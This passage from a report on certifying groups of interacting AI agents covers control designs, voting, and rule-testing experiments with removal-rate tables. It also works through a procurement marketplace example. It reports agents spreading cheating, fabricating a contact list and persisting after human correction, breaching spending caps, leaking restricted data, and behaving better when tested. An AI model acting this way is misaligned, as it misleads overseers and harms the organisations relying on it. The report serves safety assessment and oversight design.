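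| Strong responses to old information cause swings | Feedback and delay | Probably, but the threshold has to be measured |
| Identical rules can leave everyone waiting | Symmetry and shared resources | Yes, as DPBench shows |
| A shared queue can stall a growing fleet | Limited capacity and agents that wait for answers | Yes |
| Identical spares do not protect against a common cause | A shared weakness | Yes |

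The result about queues applies equally to software agents that must wait for a person to approve certain actions, so it needs no new experiment.

Groups of software agents also have an advantage over traffic. Pierucci and colleagues point out that developers can choose which agents may contact which others, which agents act first, and what each agent can read and remember. A road authority has much less control over how drivers and carmakers interact.

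### A slow supervisor above a verified controller

Engineers can keep some of the physical guarantees by limiting the LLM's role. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend using it as a slow supervisor that sets goals and limits every few seconds or minutes. A conventional controller, which engineers can verify, moves the machine and reacts within milliseconds. The LLM's outputs pass through a safety filter.

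In this design, the LLM's faults resemble familiar problems in control engineering. A slow response acts as a delay. If a request to the model fails, the controller keeps its previous settings. A wrong instruction acts as a disturbance. If engineers can limit the size of that disturbance and the controller tolerates disturbances of that size, the machine should stay close to its intended behaviour. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, and say the field's central open problem is the widespread lack of formal stability proofs.

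The hardest step is limiting how wrong an instruction can be. An LLM supervisor that sends a delivery robot to the wrong building may still be giving an instruction that the controller can carry out safely. Verified controllers also do not resolve conflicts between supervisors, such as when two supervisors send their robots down the same narrow aisle from opposite ends.

Agents that write software or place orders have no mechanical controller underneath them. The nearest equivalent is a check outside the model that blocks an action unless certain conditions are met. Akkil and colleagues recommend such checks because they work whatever the agent has concluded or been told. In their towns, for example, an agent could vote only if it was at the town hall.

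### Agents that correct each other

Adding agents can also make a group more reliable. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that a long chain can have a low risk of failure if several independent samples vote at each step and the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. In the earlier chain of 20 agents, each with an error rate of 2 per cent, a majority vote among three independent answers at each step would cut the risk of failure from 33 per cent to about 2.3 per cent.

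A vote among AI agents cannot correct a mistake that most of them make. Maloyan points out that models trained on overlapping data pick up the same biases, so their errors are never fully independent. Different models may check one another better than copies of one model would, but only if their mistakes differ.

Agents can also correct each other by sharing what they know. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. But the timing of a warning matters, as it did with Itkin's verifier. In a separate experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after an honest agent's warning if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the cheat was already accepted in the record.

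## What would certifying a population of AI agents require?

Companies usually test an AI agent alone, on a fixed set of tasks, and then deploy it among agents that other companies control. Akkil and colleagues argue that a safety assessment should cover the whole deployed system: the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A company might present its own group of agents as one system, but agents from several companies that meet only in a marketplace may not fit neatly into either category.

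A population certificate would cover such a group, but the theory behind it is unfinished. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes layered contracts between components as the minimum structure for certifying LLM agents. It concludes that researchers are producing safety mechanisms faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them. The most detailed proposals rely on experiments.

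### Testing the rules as well as the models

Whoever sets up a group of agents has to decide what happens when the group misses its goal. The system might shut down one agent or cut every agent's budget. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (red-teaming means probing a system to find its weaknesses), Chen (2026) measured how much this rule affects the agents' behaviour. Chen changed only the part of the instructions that stated the rule and kept the agents, their goals and their task the same, so any change in behaviour had to come from the rule.

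In the experiment, three agents using the same model played a game. They held 12 units of resources between them and had three rounds to contribute a required total to a common fund. Chen tested five rules for what happened if the fund was still short after a round. Most of them removed one agent, representing a shutdown or a similar penalty. If the fund was short after the last round, every remaining agent was removed. Chen ran 33,924 games in total, across seven models and 228 combinations of resources and targets. The table shows the average share of agents removed for four of the models.

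| Who goes after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end | 41% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| A random agent | 16% | 40% | 18% | 21% |
| The agent with the most votes against it | 18% | 76% | 35% | 47% |
| The poorest agent | 48% | 71% | 19% | 46% |
| The richest agent | 9% | 37% | 42% | 58% |

No rule was safest for every model. Removing the richest agent worked best for Gemini 3 Pro and worst for both Claude models. Each of the seven models had a gap of 22 to 58 percentage points between its best and worst rules.

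Removing the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 situations. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach the target without the poorest, but if one of them contributes a lot and the round still fails, that agent may become the poorest and be removed. If both contribute nothing, the rule removes the agent with 1 unit, and they are safe in the first round.

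The wording of the rule mattered too. In a one-round version with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was removed in 81 per cent of games when the instructions said it was the one at risk, and in 22 per cent when they did not say who would be removed. The rule worked the same way in both cases. Over three rounds, leaving out who was at risk lowered the rate only from 87 to 65 per cent, because the agents often worked out the rule after the first removal. A certifier who tested only single rounds would have overestimated how much this omission helped.

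Chen also compared the LLM agents with simulated players that cooperate whenever the rule allows it but act at random 10 per cent of the time:

gap = share of LLM agents removed − share of simulated players removed

For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was 48 − 4 = 44 points when the poorest agent was removed and 16 − 79 = −63 points when a random agent was removed. The second figure looks excellent mainly because the simulated players' mistakes had such heavy consequences under random removal. A certifier would need the removal rate itself as well as the gap.

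### From test results to a safety case

Chen turns the experiment into a procedure for approving rules.

1. The assessor measures the agents' resources and how hard their goal is.
2. The assessor describes each candidate rule by how far it concentrates the loss on one agent, whether it names that agent, and whether the loss falls on richer or poorer agents.
3. The simulated players and the real agents both play under each rule, in the deployment's own trial environment.
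4. The assessor rejects any rule under which the group collapses too often, exploits a member too often, or is too likely to drift into worse behaviour over time.

The remaining rules are approved for only one context and one population of agents. The results go into a safety case, which starts from the hazard that the group collapses or shifts losses onto an exposed member, even though no agent aims for this. The safety case must include the claims that the agents are the same versions as those tested and that the results stayed within the limits, along with the evidence. It also lists "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument, such as hidden communication, a changed prompt or a larger coalition of agents. After approval, the operator must watch for warning signs, such as the same kind of agent repeatedly bearing the losses.

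This is the closest of the proposals to a population certificate, but the experiment behind it is very simple. It used three agents that could not communicate, so it left out most of what happens in a real network. Chen accepts this and recommends reusing the procedure rather than the numbers. The template also leaves the operator to choose the acceptable rates of collapse and exploitation.

### Agents that belong to different organisations

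In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) ask who can run such tests. They distinguish three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations share an agreement, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

An organisation that controls every agent can assemble them in a test environment as it plans to deploy them. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then making the test more realistic in stages. The testers should also disturb the system by removing an agent, delaying answers or corrupting a result, and check whether the group recovers.

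When agents belong to several organisations, no organisation can inspect the others' agents or copy them into its own test environment. The report calls this the joint evaluation gap. It proposes that the shared agreement require every participant to join tests in a shared environment. Without such an agreement, an organisation can build stand-ins for the other agents, perhaps from copies of its own, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real agents behave.

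On the open internet, even stand-in agents may not represent the agents a system will meet, because a hostile agent may hide what it can do and the environment keeps changing after the test. The report therefore advises organisations to treat every unknown agent as untrusted.

Reid and colleagues pair the tests with controls for a running system. In a shared marketplace, these include common definitions of words such as "delivery", a waiting period before a deal becomes final, and a log in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. The report leaves each organisation to choose from them according to its risks, so it does not set a pass mark.

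### Proving that an interaction caused the harm

A certifier also needs a way to decide whether the group caused a bad test result. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, require evidence of a point where agents interact, a contribution from that point to the failure, an actual breach of one of the organisation's rules, and recorded steps that connect them. Unlike the separation test used for cars and robots, this method relies on the record of one run and does not require a second run with each agent alone.

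Ma and colleagues simulated a workflow in which five customer-service agents could each compensate a customer up to an individual limit, but the company set a lower cap on the total. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. In another workflow, an agent passed restricted information to someone not allowed to see it in 70 of 90 runs. The agent that held the information could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did. Ma and colleagues tested ten models on each of five such problems, and no model was the safest on all five, so a company cannot solve the problem simply by buying the best model.

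AI agents then diagnosed the failures and changed the workflows. In 100 new runs, the original failures occurred only three times, but a fresh audit of those runs reported 30 other problems, including 14 related interaction risks. A certifier should therefore repeat all the tests after a repair, not only the one that failed.

### Seven candidate requirements

The table lists seven things that a population certificate should cover, all of them inferences from the failures of cars, robots and software agents. The last column shows where a proposal above includes something similar for AI agents.

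| Requirement | Documented failure behind it | Similar proposal for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on amplification | Seven sedans with cruise control turned a slowdown of 6 mph into one of 25 mph | None |
| A stated range of numbers and density | A simulated clothing warehouse ran well up to about 10,000 robots an hour, then sometimes collapsed | Caps on the number of agents (Reid and colleagues) |
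| A progress requirement beside the no-harm requirement | Three small robots with a safety filter stopped before reaching their goals | Repaired workflows must still complete their task (Ma and colleagues) |
| A test of simultaneous calls on human help | Waymo's cars waited for remote assistants during the San Francisco blackout | Limits on each reviewer's workload (Reid and colleagues) |
| Tests with half-working members | Robots with dead motors and working signals held back their swarm | Deliberate faults during tests (Reid and colleagues) |
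| Tests in mixed populations | Cheating spread from one planted agent through networks of 256 | Joint tests by all participants (Reid and colleagues) |
| Renewed approval after updates | A new software rule made Waymo's parked cars honk at each other | Re-certification after any change of model, prompt or rule (Chen) |

A software agent is half-working when it still sends plausible messages but they no longer match the facts. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. The first agent would have done less damage if it had crashed, just as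 robots that lost all power did less damage than those that kept partly working.

This group already mixed different models, so variety alone did not protect it. Different models can also make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

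Each model update needs a new test, because a newer model is not necessarily safer. In Chen's game, under the rule that removed the poorest agent, 19 per cent of agents were removed with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 46 per cent with the later Claude Haiku 4.5.

### A procurement network of 200 agents

Purchasing is a realistic setting for a worked example. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers. Suppose manufacturers and their suppliers run a private marketplace with 120 buying agents and 80 selling agents. Each firm chooses its agents from one of three AI vendors. At launch, vendor A supplies 100 agents, vendor B 60 and vendor C 40. All figures in this example are invented.

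**Amplification.** Orders pass through three stages, from assemblers to component makers to suppliers of raw materials. The certifier raises customer demand by 10 per cent and measures how far orders swing at each stage. To pass, the swing at the last stage must be at most 1.5 times the swing in customer demand. If each stage enlarges the swing by a factor of 1.14, the total after three stages is 1.48, which passes. A fourth stage would bring it to 1.69, so the certificate has to specify the length of the chain. The certifier should repeat the test with demand that rises and falls over weeks and over months, because a chain that damps swings at one frequency may amplify them at another.

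**Shared limits.** One manufacturer has 25 buying agents, each with a daily limit of $10,000, and a firm-wide limit of $200,000. If every agent spends $9,000, each stays within its own limit but the total is $225,000. This is the same failure as the broken compensation cap. Telling the agents to check the balance first is not enough, because two of them may read it at the same moment and both conclude there is money left. The certifier would check that the payment system reserves the money before an agent can commit to a purchase.

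To approve up to 200 agents, the certifier also tests 240, in case performance collapses just above the limit. The certificate also limits how many buyers may negotiate with one seller at once, because a hundred buyers competing for one scarce part may behave very differently from a hundred who each want something different.

**Progress.** At least 99 per cent of orders must end in a purchase or a refusal within a day, and none may stay open for more than three days. The certifier can't measure progress by the number of messages, because two agents may exchange offers endlessly without getting closer to a deal.

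Certification should test whether human reviewers can keep up when many agents need approval at once. If a marketplace has six reviewers and each large purchase takes four minutes to approve, they can handle 90 requests an hour, more than enough on a normal day. But if a port closes and 100 buying agents ask for approval of a new supplier at almost the same time, the last of them waits about 67 minutes. If sellers keep their offers open for only 30 minutes, 45 requests succeed, and the other 55 agents have to negotiate again and rejoin the queue. To answer all 100 in half an hour, the marketplace would need 14 reviewers. Alternatively, sellers could hold their offers open while a request is in the queue. The test should also check whether reviewers catch errors, because tired reviewers may approve everything. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the queue and counting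 how many the reviewers catch.

To test the effect of half-working members, the certifier cuts five selling agents off from their stock records but lets them go on confirming orders. The certifier then compares the delays with those in a second run, in which the same five agents are switched off. If the delays are much worse in the first run, the marketplace needs a way to detect false confirmations, such as a check with the warehouse before an order counts as accepted.

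To test a mixed population, the certifier varies each vendor's share of the agents and plants one agent that gets better prices by lying about rival offers. The certifier then checks whether the other agents begin to copy it.

### What would void the certificate, and who would hold it

The certificate would cease to apply if any of these things happened:

- more than 200 agents take part, or a vendor's share moves outside the tested range;
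- a vendor changes its model, or someone changes the agents' instructions, their tools or the rules of the marketplace;
- the supply chain gains another stage;
- too few reviewers are on duty to handle the tested surge;
- agents start to make deals through channels outside the marketplace.

Chen proposes re-certification after changes of the second kind, and the other conditions follow from the tests in the example. Trading would not have to stop for each update, because the agents could keep using the old model while the certifier tests the new one. The firms' contracts would have to require vendors to give notice of updates and keep old versions available for a while.

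The company that runs the marketplace seems best placed to hold the certificate. It can refuse new members, record all transactions and pause trading, none of which a single vendor can do. Vendors would have to guarantee which model version they supply, and each firm would remain responsible for its own agents' instructions and spending limits. An independent assessor should run the tests, since the company that runs the marketplace probably earns more when more agents join.

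### Too many combinations, at too high a cost

Nobody can test every population. Even if only the number of agents from each vendor matters, 200 agents from three vendors can form 20,301 different mixes. Reid and colleagues add that agents do not behave the same way each time, so every test needs repeating, and that computing costs may become prohibitive.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare failures have to be. Suppose each run simulates one working day. After 300 runs without a failure, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of failure is below about 1 per cent a day. At 1 per cent a day, the chance of at least one failure in a year of 250 working days is still 92 per cent. To support a claim of at most about one failure a year, the certifier needs 750 runs without a failure.

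If each agent calls its model 500 times a day at a fifth of a cent per call, one run costs $200 and testing a single mix 750 times costs $150,000. Changing the vendors' shares in steps of 10 per cent gives 66 mixes, and testing each one 750 times would cost $9.9 million. Running each mix ten times and then testing the three worst 750 times each would cost about $580,000.

Under the cheaper plan, ten runs would have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a hundred days, so the certifier would have to choose the worst mixes from warning signs, such as the longest delay or the largest swing in orders. The certifier also cannot safely assume that an untested mix will behave like similar mixes, given how much the best rule varied from model to model in Chen's game.

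A better option is for the marketplace to seek approval only for its launch mix and a narrow range on either side, and to pay for more tests only when it wants to grow. The price also has to be in proportion to the possible harm, so it would make little sense to spend $150,000 certifying agents that book meeting rooms.

### Simulators that do not match deployment

Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between today's simplified simulations and real deployment. The example above has this problem because its runs last only one day. In Akkil and colleagues' simulated towns, differences between the groups took up to a week to become visible. A 15-day run of the procurement network would cost 15 times as much as a one-day run. Agents may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. The report recommends checking for this by giving them the same task several times and changing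 only whether the instructions describe it as an evaluation or as real work.

The marketplace can reduce the risk by opening in stages, with perhaps 20 agents, then 60, then 200. At each stage, the certifier compares real delays and order swings with the simulated ones, and allows more agents only if the two match. This would expose a generally inaccurate simulator but would not reliably warn of a sudden collapse near the upper limit, so the approved maximum should stay well below the largest number of agents that passed in simulation.

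### Open membership and missing responsibility

A certificate that covers at most 200 agents is useful only if someone can count them. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers who examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could trace more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people. One person with many agents can make a view held by few people look widely shared, and can return under a new name after being excluded.

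A private marketplace can solve this by checking who owns each agent before admitting it. Nobody controls admission to the open internet, and the report finds no organisation with the authority to issue identities to all agents or shut them down, so certifying a population there is probably impossible. A company could still get its own agents approved after testing them against unfamiliar, hostile agents, but this would certify only one member of the population and not how the whole population behaves.

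Assigning responsibility is a related problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. For most of the risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But neither group runs a marketplace, so a developer may not know which other agents its model will meet, and a regulator can't adjust the approval queue when it gets busy.

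Some failures also cannot be blamed on a single agent. If 25 agents each make a permitted purchase and together exceed the budget, it is arbitrary to blame the last one. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility to named roles in advance instead of looking for an agent to blame afterwards. Certification could enforce this by requiring an organisation to hold the certificate and answer for the group. If no organisation is willing to do so, the group should not be certified.

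### Alternatives to a certificate

Several other measures would be quicker to introduce. Monitoring a running system avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, and it can work well when the records are complete. For example, an AI auditor built by Ma and colleagues identified all 44 failures planted in 100 recorded runs. But an auditor that reads finished records cannot prevent the first failure. Live monitoring is faster, though in a network with several owners it works only if they share their data.

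A cap on the number of agents is easy to enforce and directly limits crowding and queues for human help. It does little against amplification or deadlock, since a line of seven cars can amplify a disturbance and two robots can deadlock. Without tests of larger groups, the choice of cap is also a guess.

Circuit breakers pause or slow a system when a measurement crosses a threshold, as stock exchanges do when prices fall too fast. Reid and colleagues propose them for agents that exhaust a shared resource or all switch suppliers at once. They also advise keeping the thresholds secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. Unlike a certificate, a breaker can limit a failure that no test predicted. However, it helps only if stopping is safe. A pause in trading may be harmless for office furniture but dangerous for hospital supplies. Restarting also needs care, because 120 buying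 agents that have been waiting may all place orders in the same minute.

Operator liability would leave the choice of precautions to the company that knows the system best. Saeri and colleagues mention liability and compulsory insurance among the measures that could make companies bear costs that now fall on others. A marketplace that had to pay for every failed delivery, for example, would have a strong reason to hire enough reviewers. But an injured firm would have to prove what caused its loss, and Reid and colleagues warn that the records needed may be held by several organisations and not fit together. Liability also works poorly if the damage is larger than the operator can pay.

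These measures would work better alongside a certificate than in place of one. Tests of the whole group can show where to set a cap and a circuit breaker's threshold, and a court could treat a breach of the certificate's conditions as evidence of negligence. A full certificate would be excessive for many current uses, though. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and that customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. For such systems, a spending limit, a complete log and a person authorized to stop the system may be enough.
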